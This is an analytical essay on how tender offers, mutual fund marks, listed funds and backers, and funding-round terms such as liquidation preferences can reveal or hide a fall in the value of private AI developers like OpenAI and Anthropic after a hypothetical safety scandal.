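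Independent appraisers estimate the value of common shares from the last funding round, comparable listed companies, cash flow forecasts and recent share transactions. They repeat the appraisal every year, or sooner after a "material event" (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*). The appraisal is normally below the tender price because common shares lack the extra rights of preferred shares and tender buyers often pay the preferred price anyway. If a developer had a tender price of $100 and an appraisal of $60, someone who read the appraisal as an update of the tender price would wrongly conclude that the shares had lost 40% of their value.

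A low appraisal makes a company's options more attractive to staff, so the company has less reason to resist it than a low tender price. But the appraisal is of limited use as a guide after a scandal, because it can be a year old, companies don't normally publish it, and Smalera notes that appraisers typically ignore anonymous secondary trades, which are among the few prices that could react quickly.

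### The tenders of 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has completed a tender about every ten months since early 2024, most recently in August 2026. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. In earlier tenders it had brought in outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. The company had been preparing the sale since its March funding round and used the same $852 billion valuation as that round.

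| Tender | Amount sold | Valuation | Nearest earlier or simultaneous funding round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 | Up to about $1 billion planned | $86 billion | $27–29 billion, April 2023 | About three times higher |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | $157 billion, October 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $300 billion, earlier in 2025 | 67% higher |
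| Anthropic, opened February 2026 | $5.5 billion, probably less | $350 billion | $350 billion before new money, February 2026 | None |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | $852 billion, March 2026 | None |

The tender in Anthropic's row had the same price per share as the company's funding round, although it looks 8% cheaper. The round closed on 12 February at a headline valuation of $380 billion, according to Dataconomy. That figure includes the $30 billion that investors had just put in. Without it, the shares that existed before the round were valued at $350 billion, the same as in the tender.

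The amount is less certain. Zheng and Wilkins list the tender at $5.5 billion and date it to February, when it opened. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* describes a plan for outside investors to buy $5 billion to $6 billion in shares, a range whose midpoint is $5.5 billion. 金融界, citing the technology news site The Information, later reported that the final size was smaller than the buyers had wanted. The $5.5 billion therefore looks like the amount investors offered to buy, and employees probably sold less.

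No tender in the table had a valuation below that of the nearest funding round. The companies may still have lost value between tenders, because a board that expects an embarrassingly low price can delay the tender.

### Why the price barely moves with news

In summer 2025, SoftBank bought $1 billion of OpenAI employees' shares at a valuation of $300 billion. At about the same time, OpenAI was negotiating the larger sale at $500 billion, a valuation 67% higher. According to Fortune, the SoftBank valuation was lower because talks on that purchase had begun earlier.

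Anthropic's tender shows the same delay more clearly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that by 4 February the company was planning a sale at $350 billion or more. The tender closed around the start of April. Smalera notes that within days Anthropic disclosed annualised revenue of more than $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. On 15 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported that investors were offering more than twice the tender valuation. If news that good did not change the tender price, an ordinary scandal during the same weeks probably would not have changed it either.

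Smalera offers a harsher explanation than delay, arguing that a tender is "a curated transaction at a curated price". The lead investors usually own shares already, so a high price raises the value of those shares, and no outsider can undercut them with a lower bid. He adds that the company's preferred price, the funding round and the tax appraisal all draw on much the same information, so their agreement proves little. He concedes that buyers put in real cash and don't want to overpay. Smalera writes for Augment, a platform that earns money from the secondary trades he considers more informative. His main example, Anthropic's tender, fits his argument imperfectly because the price turned out far too low, and investors who wanted a flattering valuation would have chosen a higher one.

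That restraint is weaker when the company is the buyer. Suppose a scandal had cut OpenAI's true value by 20% before the August 2026 buyback. If OpenAI had still bought $7 billion of shares at the old price, it would have overpaid by $1.4 billion, about 0.2% of its true value, and its official valuation would have stayed at $852 billion. There is no sign that OpenAI did this. Caplight had valued it at $933 billion in July, so the buyback price was more likely too low. In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a valuation 47% above the buyback's.

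Even perfectly negotiated tender prices would come too rarely to measure reputational loss well. With ten months, or about 210 trading days, between two tenders and a daily volatility of 4%, the smallest detectable fall would be about 80%, calculated in logarithms and assuming no reading error.

### Size, take-up and delay

Since the price is fixed, any effect of bad news has to appear elsewhere. Employees can sell more or less than usual, buyers can reduce their commitments, and the company can postpone or cancel the sale.

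The number of shares sold is hard to interpret even when it is accurate. In October 2025, OpenAI's employees sold 64% of the maximum but 110% of the original $6 billion target, so the response could be read as weak or strong. According to Newsio, people inside the company took the unsold portion as a sign of confidence in its prospects, but it could equally be described as a sign that OpenAI had set the maximum too high.

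Rule changes also affect the total. Parameter reports that more than 600 people sold shares in that tender and that about 75 reached the individual limit, which OpenAI had raised from $10 million to $30 million because investors wanted more stock. The old limit would have reduced those 75 people's sales by $1.5 billion in total. Nearly a quarter of the $6.6 billion therefore came from a rule change and is not evidence of whether employees had lost faith in the company.

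A better measure would be the share of eligible employees who sell, but the number eligible is rarely public. Even if it were, a high rate would be ambiguous, because employees can sell or donate shares without having changed their opinion of the employer. Zheng and Wilkins mention employees who sell to pay for weddings or homes. According to 金融界, options and restricted shares can leave staff with tax bills and no cash to pay them, a problem that grows the longer a listing is delayed. Caplight's chief executive, Javier Avalos, said many OpenAI employees had fully earned their shares some time ago, which put pressure on the company to let them sell. Some staff also moved shares they kept into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with tax advantages, according to Particle.news.

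An expected listing can raise or lower the rate. Employees who fear a long wait may sell now, while those who expect a higher price after the listing will keep their shares. The second motive seems to have been stronger at Anthropic, where some employees kept their shares for that reason. SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company listed in November at about $1.5 trillion.

Selling rates also depend on the gap between the tender price and what employees think their shares are worth. If Anthropic's staff had valued the company at $800 billion, that value would have had to fall by 56% before a tender at $350 billion seemed fair. A scandal that cut the company's value by a third would still have left it at $533 billion, and a patient employee would have kept their shares. Employees' selling decisions are appealing evidence because employees may know about safety failures long before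 the public does, but a tender priced too low gives them little reason to act on what they know.

Delay is easier to observe, but only if someone has leaked the original schedule. Suppose one tender in ten is delayed in ordinary times, and half are delayed after a serious loss of confidence. A delay would then multiply the odds of such a loss by five, so an observer who had thought it 20% likely should now think it about 56% likely. These rates are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well because companies can postpone tenders without announcing it. The calculation also gives only the probability of serious damage, not the percentage of the company's value that was lost.

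### OpenAI's tender during the crisis of November 2023

In autumn 2023 Thrive Capital was leading a tender that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. This was a governance crisis, and the board did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular safety promise, but it is still a useful test because the news was sudden and the tender was already open. Employees were due to finish selling at the beginning of December, according to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

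On 18 November, one day after Altman's firing, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale "hangs in the balance". It had been in its final stages and might have closed as soon as December. An observer could reasonably infer that some buyers might no longer consider the shares worth the agreed price and might withdraw. But there was no new price from which to estimate the loss. Much of the danger also wasn't reputational. Senior executives were leaving, and an AI developer that loses its staff is worth less even if every customer still trusts it.

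OpenAI and Altman agreed on his return late on Tuesday 21 November. The Information then reported that the tender was back on track at $86 billion, that buyers would take up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, and that the deal should close in December. The parties had set the $86 billion price before the crisis and hadn't renegotiated it, so comparing it with the price from before the dismissal doesn't show whether OpenAI had lost any value.

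Individual investors' commitments were more informative. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had promised about $100 million before the dismissal, around a tenth of the planned sale. The Information could not establish whether the firm still intended to invest. If another investor had replaced it, neither the price nor the total would have changed.

In December, the tender did not close on schedule, which suggested that the crisis had done some damage. Buyers might have been reconsidering, or the company and its lawyers might have needed time to deal with a new board. But ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion* recounts that, according to Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI was also discussing a new funding round at a valuation of $100 billion or more. If those talks were a fair guide to demand, an observer who saw only the delay would have been too pessimistic.

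The sale was complete by 17 February 2024, at a valuation of $86 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) attributes the delay to Altman's dismissal. Reuters' *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after deal, NYT reports* (2024) gave the valuation as "$80 billion or more", and a reader who took it to be exactly $80 billion might have suspected a 7% cut.

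If the buyers could still withdraw in February, their decision to go ahead suggests they thought the shares were worth at least what they paid. That sets a lower limit on their valuation of OpenAI, but it doesn't measure how much value the company lost because of the crisis. If OpenAI would have been worth $100 billion without the crisis, it could have lost 14% of that value and the tender would still have gone through at $86 billion.

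## Mutual fund marks and listed holders of private shares

A developer that postpones a tender offer after bad news can't stop mutual funds from revaluing the shares they own. Investors can buy or redeem shares in a US mutual fund on any business day at net asset value, which is the value of the fund's holdings minus its liabilities, divided by the number of fund shares. The fund therefore needs a daily value for every holding, even one that nobody has traded for months. A mark is the value the fund assigns to a holding that has no market price. US funds have to publish some of their marks, and journalists used those of one Fidelity fund to track X's (formerly Twitter's) decline in value for nearly two years.

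### How a fund arrives at a mark

Many fund managers start with the price per share in the latest funding round and adjust it for market conditions or large secondary trades, as Shannon (2026) explains in *Why Seeking Anthropic Exposure Via a Fund or ETF Probably Isn’t Worth It*. Suppose a fund paid $100 a share in a developer's March round, and comparable listed companies have fallen 20% by June. Applying that fall gives a mark of $80. If the developer's revenue has grown much faster than those companies' revenue, the fund might settle on $90. Another fund might keep the last price paid, $100. Funds can also use a model, for example by multiplying the developer's expected revenue by the ratio of value to revenue at listed companies.

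A fund family, meaning all the funds of one management company, commonly has a single valuation committee that sets the rules and reviews the marks. After a safety scandal, the committee has no new funding round to copy, and the share prices of comparable companies contain little information about damage to one developer's reputation. Someone therefore has to propose and defend a percentage markdown for lost trust. A committee that only follows the comparable companies will miss the damage, as would some of the secondary platforms' pricing models.

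### When outsiders see the mark

A US fund reports its monthly holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form N-PORT. The SEC's *Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026) summarises the current rules, which require the fund to file reports for all three months of a fiscal quarter within 60 days of the quarter's end. Only the third month's report becomes public.

If a fund's quarter ends on 30 September and a scandal breaks that morning, a mark that reflects it could be public by the end of November. If the scandal breaks a day later, the next mark that must become public is the one for 31 December, which the fund has until 1 March to file. The delay therefore ranges from about two months to five.

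In 2024 the SEC adopted amendments that would make funds' holdings for every month public 60 days after the month ends. An association of funds challenged the amendments in court, and the SEC delayed them until November 2027. In February 2026 the SEC proposed to drop monthly publication, partly because outsiders might use frequent disclosures to work out a fund's trading strategy.

Some funds publish more than the rules require. CNN (2024) reported on a Fidelity filing dated 30 December 2023 that contained values for 30 November, a delay of one month. Funds in the same family nearly always use the same mark, so an observer can also combine those whose fiscal quarters end in different months. This might yield a mark for every month, even under the current rules.

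Late publication is inconvenient but does not distort the measurement. An analyst who studies a March scandal in September can still compare the February mark with the April one. The April mark may itself be out of date, which is a more serious problem.

### How far funds disagree and how often marks change

The main evidence on both points comes from *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, by Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, which went through several versions before its publication in 2023. The 2021 version uses quarterly marks from 2010 to 2018 for 334 securities of 199 private companies, held by 235 funds in 43 fund families. The researchers matched each security to its funding round, so differences in contract terms could not explain why two funds valued the same security differently.

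Researchers measured disagreement between fund families as the standard deviation of the families' marks divided by their average. If one family reports $19 and another $22, the disagreement is 10.3%. It averaged 9.6% across families, and was below 5.3% in half of cases but above 24.8% in a tenth of them. Among funds in the same family, it averaged only 0.1%, which the researchers attribute to shared valuation committees. Marks from fifty funds in one family therefore provide about as much information as a mark from one of them.

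Fund managers' marks for WeWork, the office rental company, were an extreme case of disagreement. The Kenan Institute's *Taming Unicorns* reports that their marks for shares from a single funding round implied company values of $41 billion, $30 billion and $25 billion in the same quarter.

The gaps between funds' marks change over time, so they can affect the measured percentage fall in a way that a constant percentage gap would not. Morningstar (2023) followed three fund families that held Pinterest before its listing and employed the same outside manager, Wellington. In May 2015 Hartford's mark was nearly 10% below those of Vanguard and John Hancock. At one point in 2018 John Hancock's mark was 25% above Vanguard's. Each of the three had the highest mark in at least one quarter.

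If the 9.6% is treated as a reading error, the smallest detectable fall is roughly 62%, calculated in logarithms, for marks a quarter (63 trading days) apart and a daily volatility of 4%. Monthly marks would lower it to about 47%. These figures are probably optimistic, because fund families that all copy the last funding round can agree and still be wrong.

They are also optimistic because they assume that every mark is fresh. In the 2021 version of the study, the mark didn't change in 46% of quarters, and the average security changed price every 2.3 quarters, compared with every 2.5 quarters in the 2019 draft of *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*. Funds valued 38% of holdings at exactly the price of a funding round. When a company completed a new round, funds marked 86% of the newly issued securities and about 60% of securities from earlier rounds at the new price at the next quarter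 end.

These updates were large enough to affect the funds' own returns. In the ten days after a new funding round, funds that held the company earned an average of 0.40% more than expected. They would not have earned this predictable gain if their marks had already been up to date.

Almost all of those updates were increases. Agarwal and colleagues found 96 follow-on rounds, with an average price rise of 47%, and only six down rounds, in which the share price was lower than in the previous round. Their results therefore offer little direct evidence on how quickly funds recognise bad news. Morningstar found that in the first half of 2022 fund companies hesitated to cut private marks as fast as listed shares fell, which suggests that bad news may take even longer than good news to appear in the marks.

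When a fund does cut its mark, it may be correcting its own mistake. The Firsthand Technology Value Fund had valued SoloPower, a private solar company, at more than four times what it paid. In December 2010 SoloPower raised money at the same share price as in its previous round, and the fund cut its mark by more than 70%. Someone who watched only the mark might have thought that something had gone badly wrong at SoloPower.

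### Whether managers distort marks on purpose

Slow marks can be partly corrected, but deliberate distortion would be harder to remove, and the 2019 draft appeared to find some. Funds near the top of league tables raised their private marks more around year-end funding rounds than lower-ranked funds did. The researchers interpreted this as opportunistic, because high-ranked funds attract new money, which gives managers near the top a strong reason to finish the year well.

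Agarwal and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in the published version. They tested whether differences in valuation practice came from access to information, fear of lawsuits, or strategic management of the fund's net asset value, and found support only for access to information. Fund families with larger private holdings or better access revised their marks more often when there was no public news, and their revisions followed those of other families less closely.

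The change may be due to the data, since the Kenan Institute's account of the earlier draft refers to 2010 to 2016, while the 2021 version runs to 2018. The year-end pattern also depended on few events. If the 96 follow-on rounds were spread evenly over the calendar, about 24 took place in a final quarter, and the researchers had to divide the funds involved by rank. Two more years of data could easily remove a pattern based on so few events. The published finding deserves more weight, although a lack of evidence for manipulation across 43 families doesn't rule it out at any one of them.

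An observer has reason to prefer marks from fund families with large stakes. These families are more likely to receive detailed reports from the developer, so their valuation committees may learn that customers are leaving before newspapers report it.

### Marks on older shares

Most of the same economists later examined whether the level of the marks was right. *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) looks at funds' junior stakes, which are shares from earlier rounds whose holders are usually paid after later investors if the company is sold cheaply.

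They assumed that investors in the newest round had paid a fair price, then calculated the company value that would justify it. They used an option-pricing model to value the older shares, given that company value and each round's contract terms. Funds' marks on junior shares they had bought directly from the company were on average 43% above the model's values. In the model, the newest shares were worth 48.5% more than the junior ones, so funds were valuing both at nearly the same price.

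The 43% figure depends on a model that assumed annual volatility of 90% and a three-year wait until a sale or listing. But closing the gap between old and new shares would have required volatility above 300%, a wait of more than 15 years, or a company worth over five times its headline valuation (the newest share price multiplied by the total number of shares). The researchers think naive optimism is a more likely explanation than deliberate inflation, partly because funds also overpaid when they bought junior shares from other investors.

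The excess shrank after down rounds, so fund marks can exaggerate the loss from a scandal. For example, a fund might mark a junior share at $143 when it is worth $100. If the share's value falls to $80 after a scandal and a down round, and the fund then marks it only 20% too high, at $96, the mark has fallen by 33% and the true value by 20%. An observer relying on the marks would overstate the percentage loss by more than half. The excess was also smaller within a year of a stock market listing, so it may be modest for OpenAI's shares if the company lists in 2027.

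### A formula for slow marks

A simple way to describe a slow mark is as a mixture of the true value and the previous mark:

new mark = a × true value + (1 − a) × old mark

The weight *a* lies between 0, where the mark never moves, and 1, where it is always current. Suppose *a* is 0.4, the mark starts at $100, and a scandal cuts the true value to $90, where it stays. The next mark is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 100 = $96, and the two after that are $93.60 and $92.16. If the marks are quarterly, more than a fifth of the loss is still missing after the third one.

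A weight of 0.4 per quarter is close to what the study of fund families implies. If a family has a 40% chance of updating its mark in any quarter, it will do so every 2.5 quarters on average, and the average mark across many such families will follow the formula. But a single family's mark will probably not change in the first quarter, and will later change by the full 10% at once. About one family in five will still not have updated its mark after three quarters.

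An analyst who knows *a* can run the formula backwards:

true value = (new mark − (1 − a) × old mark) ÷ a

With marks of $100 and $96 and a weight of 0.4, this recovers the $90. But dividing by the weight also magnifies mistakes, so if the committee's new mark is $1 too high, the estimate of the true value is $2.50 too high. The weight is uncertain too. If *a* were really 0.8, the same two marks would mean the true value had fallen only to $95, half the loss.

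### Fidelity's marks of X

X, formerly Twitter, is a useful test because its shares stopped trading publicly and its troubles were partly about trust. Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion in October 2022, and Fidelity helped finance the purchase. Fidelity's Blue Chip Growth Fund then published monthly values for its stake.

| Date of the mark | Value of the fund's stake | Fall since October 2022 |
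|---|---|---|
| End of October 2022 | $19.66 million | – |
| 30 November 2022 | $8.63 million | 56% |
| 28 April 2023 | $6.55 million | 67% |
| 30 November 2023 | Just under $5.6 million | 72% |
| 29 February 2024 | $5.28 million | 73% |
| End of July 2024 | $5.5 million | 72% |
| End of August 2024 | About $4.2 million, calculated from the percentage | 79% |

Fortune (2023) reported the first cut, and Reuters' *Fidelity marks down value of Twitter stake again* (2023) reported three by the end of April. CNN reported that the marks rose slightly several times in summer 2023, around when Linda Yaccarino became chief executive. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg's calculations, reported that by November they had fallen 19% from the level in a September filing. *Fidelity cuts value of X stake, implying 73% decline in former Twitter* (Diaz, 2024) gives the February 2024 figure.

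A weight of 0.4 per month is too low to produce Fidelity's first cut. Fidelity lowered its mark by 56% in November 2022, but the formula would have produced a fall of only 40% even if X had become worthless that month. So a fund family can react within a month when it has reason to. The mark was about $5.6 million both at the end of November 2023 and two months later, and then Fidelity cut it by roughly a quarter in August 2024 alone. No single weight fits both the steady months and the sudden cuts.

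Part of Fidelity's first cut, 56% in November, corrected an inflated starting point, like the readjustment effect in accounting frauds. The cut therefore does not show that X lost 56% of its value that month. Fidelity's October mark was the price it had just paid, which Musk had agreed to months earlier. Fortune noted that Twitter's value already looked much lower than the bid when the company sued him to complete the purchase.

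Debt magnified the rest of the fall in the value of X's shares. Musk's purchase left the company with about $13 billion of debt. If that debt financed part of the $44 billion price, the shares were worth $31 billion at the start. Lenders are repaid before shareholders, so a 10% fall in the value of the business, or $4.4 billion, would cut the value of the shares by 14%.

News reports mostly ignored the difference between the value of X's shares and the value of the whole company, including its debt. The Express Tribune's *X’s value gone down by almost 79% since Elon Musk's takeover* (2024) put the company at $9.4 billion by applying the markdown of the shares to the whole $44 billion purchase price. If the shares were worth 21.3% of the original $31 billion and the debt was still worth its full $13 billion, the business was worth about $19.6 billion, a fall of 55%. Fortune (2024) also got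 the date wrong, pairing the $9.4 billion with the stake's value at the end of July, which would have implied $12.3 billion by the same method.

Lost advertising is harder to classify. It is a reputational loss in the strict sense if an advertiser left because it no longer trusted X to keep its brand away from offensive posts, but not if the advertiser cut its budget because of a weak economy. X also reportedly laid off half its staff, and Musk warned that it might go bankrupt. Fidelity published only one number for the combined effect of all this.

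Fidelity was also under little pressure to get this number exactly right. The Blue Chip Growth Fund was worth more than $49 billion, so a 50% error in a $5.6 million holding would have changed the fund's value by about 0.006%. X's marks as a separate company ended when Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired it in March 2025.

On this evidence, a series of marks can show that a private company has lost most of its value and roughly when its investors accepted that, but not how much of the loss was reputational.

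### Marks of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The marks on Anthropic's shares before its listing differed by more than most of those in the Agarwal study. Shannon compared them after adjusting for a 10-for-1 share split. The company's May funding round valued it at $965 billion, or $58.90 a share.

| Holder | Date | Mark per share | Implied value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearBridge Select Fund | 30 September | $58.90 | $965 billion |
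| Tema Electrification ETF | 30 September | $85.10 | About $1.39 trillion |
| T. Rowe Price | 30 October | $91.65 | About $1.50 trillion |
| Fidelity | Latest disclosure by early November | About $82, calculated from the valuation | About $1.35 trillion |

The Fidelity valuation comes from *How Fidelity Built Its Anthropic Bet* (Welch, 2026). T. Rowe's mark is a month later than ClearBridge's, and Anthropic filed its prospectus in between, so timing may explain some of the difference between those two marks. Timing can't explain the 44% gap between ClearBridge's and Tema's marks, which have the same date.

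In September the secondary platform Caplight valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion. If that was right, Tema's mark was nearly current, while ClearBridge's hadn't moved since May. The formula would give Tema a weight close to 1 and ClearBridge a weight of exactly 0. Anthropic could have lost 31% of its value in a scandal before ClearBridge's mark became too high. A committee that held to the last round would have had no reason to change the mark, and an observer would have recorded no loss.

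An observer should therefore compare each fund's marks only with that fund's earlier marks. If an observer used ClearBridge's mark as the value before a scandal and Tema's as the value after it, the comparison would show a 44% gain regardless of the scandal's effect.

OpenAI has fewer independent marks. Morningstar's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic* counted 89 funds holding its shares and 131 holding Anthropic's. But *Which Funds Have the Largest Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI* (Welch, 2026) estimates that fund companies had $3.5 billion in OpenAI, including $1.7 billion from Capital Group and $1.1 billion from Fidelity, so two valuation committees were responsible for about 80% of the money. Smaller developers may have no mark, since US mutual funds held only 205 private companies in June 2024, by Morningstar's count.

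Some reports give a holding's weight in the fund instead of its mark. T. Rowe Price Blue Chip Growth, for instance, had about 0.69% of its assets in OpenAI in June 2026. A change in that weight is poor evidence of a change in OpenAI's value, because the weight also changes when the fund buys more OpenAI shares or its other holdings rise or fall.

An observer could try to detect a markdown before the filing by watching the fund's daily net asset value. The Tema Photonics & Optical ETF had more than 9% of its assets in Anthropic, so a 10% cut in the mark would have lowered its net asset value by at least 0.9% that day. An observer who knew the fund's other holdings and their prices could infer the cut from the part of the decline they didn't explain. At the T. Rowe fund, a 10% cut in OpenAI's mark would change net asset value by only 0.07%, a change that small trades in other shares could easily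 mask.

### Listed funds with private AI shares

Some funds that hold private AI shares are themselves listed, so their prices change throughout the trading day. Many are closed-end funds, which have a fixed number of shares. Investors who want to leave must sell their shares to someone else because they can't redeem them at net asset value, so the share price can move far from that value.

The Fundrise Innovation Fund (VCX) owns shares in OpenAI, and when it listed in March 2026 it also held shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, both then private. On its fourth day of trading, its shares reached $314.99, more than 16 times its recent net asset value of $18.97 per share, according to Yahoo Finance Canada's *Fund With Stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic Jumps 1,200% Above Asset Value*. An earlier version of the story, in Yahoo Finance, gave that day's price as $230. A lock-up agreement barred holders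 of most of the shares from selling, so buyers competed for the small remainder.

When VCX traded at $314.99 a share, its holdings accounted for 6% of the price. If OpenAI had made up a fifth of the fund and a scandal had halved OpenAI's value, net asset value would have fallen by 10%, or $1.90 a share, which is 0.6% of the share price. By comparison, the two prices in the Yahoo stories differed by 37%. VCX's price mostly reflected demand for any way to own private AI shares.

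British investment trusts, which are also closed-end funds, have smaller stakes. Hedgeweek's *UK retail investors already own Anthropic, through investment trusts* reports that Anthropic made up 9% of Baillie Gifford US Growth in September 2026, 8.3% of the Schiehallion Fund and 4% of Scottish Mortgage. Only Baillie Gifford US Growth disclosed a position in OpenAI, at 0.8% of its assets. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would lower that trust's asset value by 0.08%, so its share price is useless for measuring how safety news affects OpenAI.

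### Listed backers

Large companies that invested in AI developers have share prices without these restrictions on supply. Microsoft and SoftBank have backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Alphabet have backed Anthropic. The arithmetic is the same as for the trusts:

change in the backer's value = stake as a share of the backer's value × change in the stake's value

If a stake in a private developer makes up 5% of a listed backer's value, a 10% fall in the stake lowers the backer's value by 0.5%. If the backer's daily volatility is 1.5%, which is low for a technology company, the smallest detectable fall over three trading days is about 7.3%. The backer would lose 5% if the developer became worthless, and an observer would usually miss it. The stake would have to be about 15% of the backer's value for a 50% fall in the developer's value to be detectable.

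SoftBank is a better candidate than Microsoft because it is mainly an investment company, with no software business of comparable size to dilute the effect. If OpenAI made up 30% of SoftBank's value and SoftBank's shares had a daily volatility of 3%, an observer could usually detect a fall in OpenAI of about 48% over three days. SoftBank's shares could still fall because of its debts or its other investments.

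Backers also have other connections to the developers. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia cut its financial backstop for OpenAI from $250 billion to under $120 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*). In the same week a 13F, a quarterly US filing of holdings in listed shares, showed swings of $20 billion in Nvidia's stakes in SpaceX and Intel. If OpenAI's reputation had suffered that week, Nvidia's share price would have reflected the damage together with these changes and investors' views on future chip sales. For Alphabet, even the direction of the effect would be unclear, because a scandal at Anthropic would reduce the value of Alphabet's stake but might bring customers to its own Gemini models.

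Backers' accounts can be more informative than their share prices because they sometimes include a value for the stake itself. The Kenan Institute gives two examples. In November 2019, SoftBank's Vision Fund cut the value of its WeWork stake by 74%, from $29.6 billion to $7.8 billion. The tobacco company Altria, which had paid $12.8 billion for 35% of the e-cigarette maker Juul, cut the value of that stake by $4.5 billion, or about 35%, after the US Food and Drug Administration increased its scrutiny of Juul.

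Juul is the closer parallel to an AI developer in trouble over safety, because it was scrutinized for possible harm from its product. But the $4.5 billion includes whatever Altria expected Juul to lose from restrictions on sales. An analyst would have to subtract these direct costs of regulation before calling any of the remainder reputational.

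## Funding rounds: how contract terms can hide a fall in value

Many fund marks, tender prices and secondary-market models start from the price of the latest funding round. Professional investors negotiated and paid that price, but they were paying for contract terms as well as shares. If those terms are generous enough, investors may pay the old share price for a company that has lost a third of its value.

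### How a headline valuation treats unequal shares as equal

Reports of a funding round usually give the headline valuation:

headline valuation = price of the newest share × total number of shares

The total includes preferred shares, common shares and employee options, even options that the company has set aside for future staff but not yet granted. The formula works for most listed companies because their shares are nearly all identical. A private company usually creates a new class of preferred shares each time it raises money, and the formula values every older share as if it had the same rights as the newest class.

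The $6 billion valuation reported for the payments company Square in 2014 was far too high. In October of that year, Square sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each, and newspapers applied that price to all 388 million of its shares. But the new shares had rights that common shares lacked. If another company bought Square, their holders would get their money back before anyone else. If Square listed, they would get stock worth at least $18.56 for each share. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated that a common share was worth $5.62 and the whole company $2.2 billion. Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the money it raised that day. The buyers from the 2014 round received an extra $93 million of shares under their guarantee.

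Sometimes shares issued in the same funding round have different prices. Sacra's *Valuation & Funding History* lists six kinds of share in the Series E round of Perplexity, an AI search company, at prices from $49.23 to $69.54. The $20 billion valuation corresponds to the highest price; at the lowest, the same number of shares would be worth $14.2 billion.

### A flat round that hides a 35% fall

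Suppose a new investor pays $10 billion for preferred shares that represent 10% of an AI developer. The contract includes a liquidation preference, which entitles the investor to $10 billion before other holders receive anything if the company is sold. The investor can instead convert the preferred shares into common shares and take 10% of the proceeds. Suppose also that the company is equally likely to be sold for $100 billion or $30 billion.

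| | Sale at $100 billion | Sale at $30 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investor | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| All other holders | $90 billion | $20 billion | $55 billion |
| Whole company | $100 billion | $30 billion | $65 billion |

The investor breaks even, so $10 billion is a fair price for this contract. The headline valuation is $10 billion divided by 10%, or $100 billion, although the company's expected value is only $65 billion.

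Suppose the previous round was also at $100 billion, and investors in that round bought plain shares at a fair price. A scandal has since made the $30 billion sale as likely as the better one, so the company has lost 35% of its value. Anyone who compares the two headline valuations will still see a flat round and no loss. Without the preference, the investor would have paid only $6.5 billion for 10%, and the headline valuation would have dropped to $65 billion.

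The overstatement distorts the comparison only when it differs between rounds, usually because the terms have changed:

true change = (1 + headline change) × (1 + old overstatement) ÷ (1 + new overstatement) − 1

In the example, the headline valuation is accurate in the old round and 54% too high in the new one, so an unchanged headline means the company's true value fell by 35% (1 ÷ 1.54 − 1 ≈ −0.35).

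SpaceX may have had a larger hidden fall in August 2008. During the financial crisis and after a third failed test flight, it sold shares at $3.88, up from $3.00 in March 2007, and its headline valuation rose by 36%. But the new investors had a right to twice their money back in a sale, ahead of all other shareholders. After adjusting for these terms, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that SpaceX's value had fallen by 67%. They don't accuse the company of manipulation, since nervous investors in a crisis might well have insisted on such terms.

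### Terms that apply in a sale

The liquidation preference in the example returns the investor's money once, which is the usual arrangement, but some contracts set the preference at a multiple of the investment. If it were twice the investment, the investor would take $20 billion from the $30 billion sale and leave $10 billion for everyone else. Uber once issued shares with a preference of 1.25 times their price, and the advertising technology company AppNexus issued some with a preference of twice their price.

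When several groups of investors have preferences, the amount each receives can depend on how they rank. Suppose a company sells for $30 billion when earlier investors are owed $40 billion and the new investor is owed $10 billion. If they all rank equally, the new investor gets a fifth of the money, or $6 billion. If the new investor ranks first, it gets the full $10 billion.

A participation right lets the investor take the preference and then share in what remains. In the $100 billion sale, the investor would get $10 billion plus 10% of the other $90 billion, for a total of $19 billion. Some contracts cap the total.

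### Terms that apply when a company lists

Preferred shares usually convert into common shares automatically when a company lists, which ends their liquidation preference. For the median company that Gornall and Strebulaev studied, the newest investors would get all their money back in a sale at half the headline valuation, but would lose 45% of it in a listing at the same value. OpenAI plans to list, so a protection that survives a listing would be worth more to its investors than an ordinary liquidation preference.

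One such protection is a guaranteed return when the company lists. If an investor owns 10% and is guaranteed $10 billion, but the company lists at $50 billion, the stake would be worth only $5 billion. The company then has to issue the investor extra shares until it owns 20%, which dilutes the other shareholders' stakes.

Other contracts cancel the automatic conversion if the listing price is too low. Listing a company is hard while some investors keep their preferred shares, so in practice these investors can veto the listing. SpaceX, for example, once exempted all its preferred shares from conversion in any listing that valued the company at less than $6 billion.

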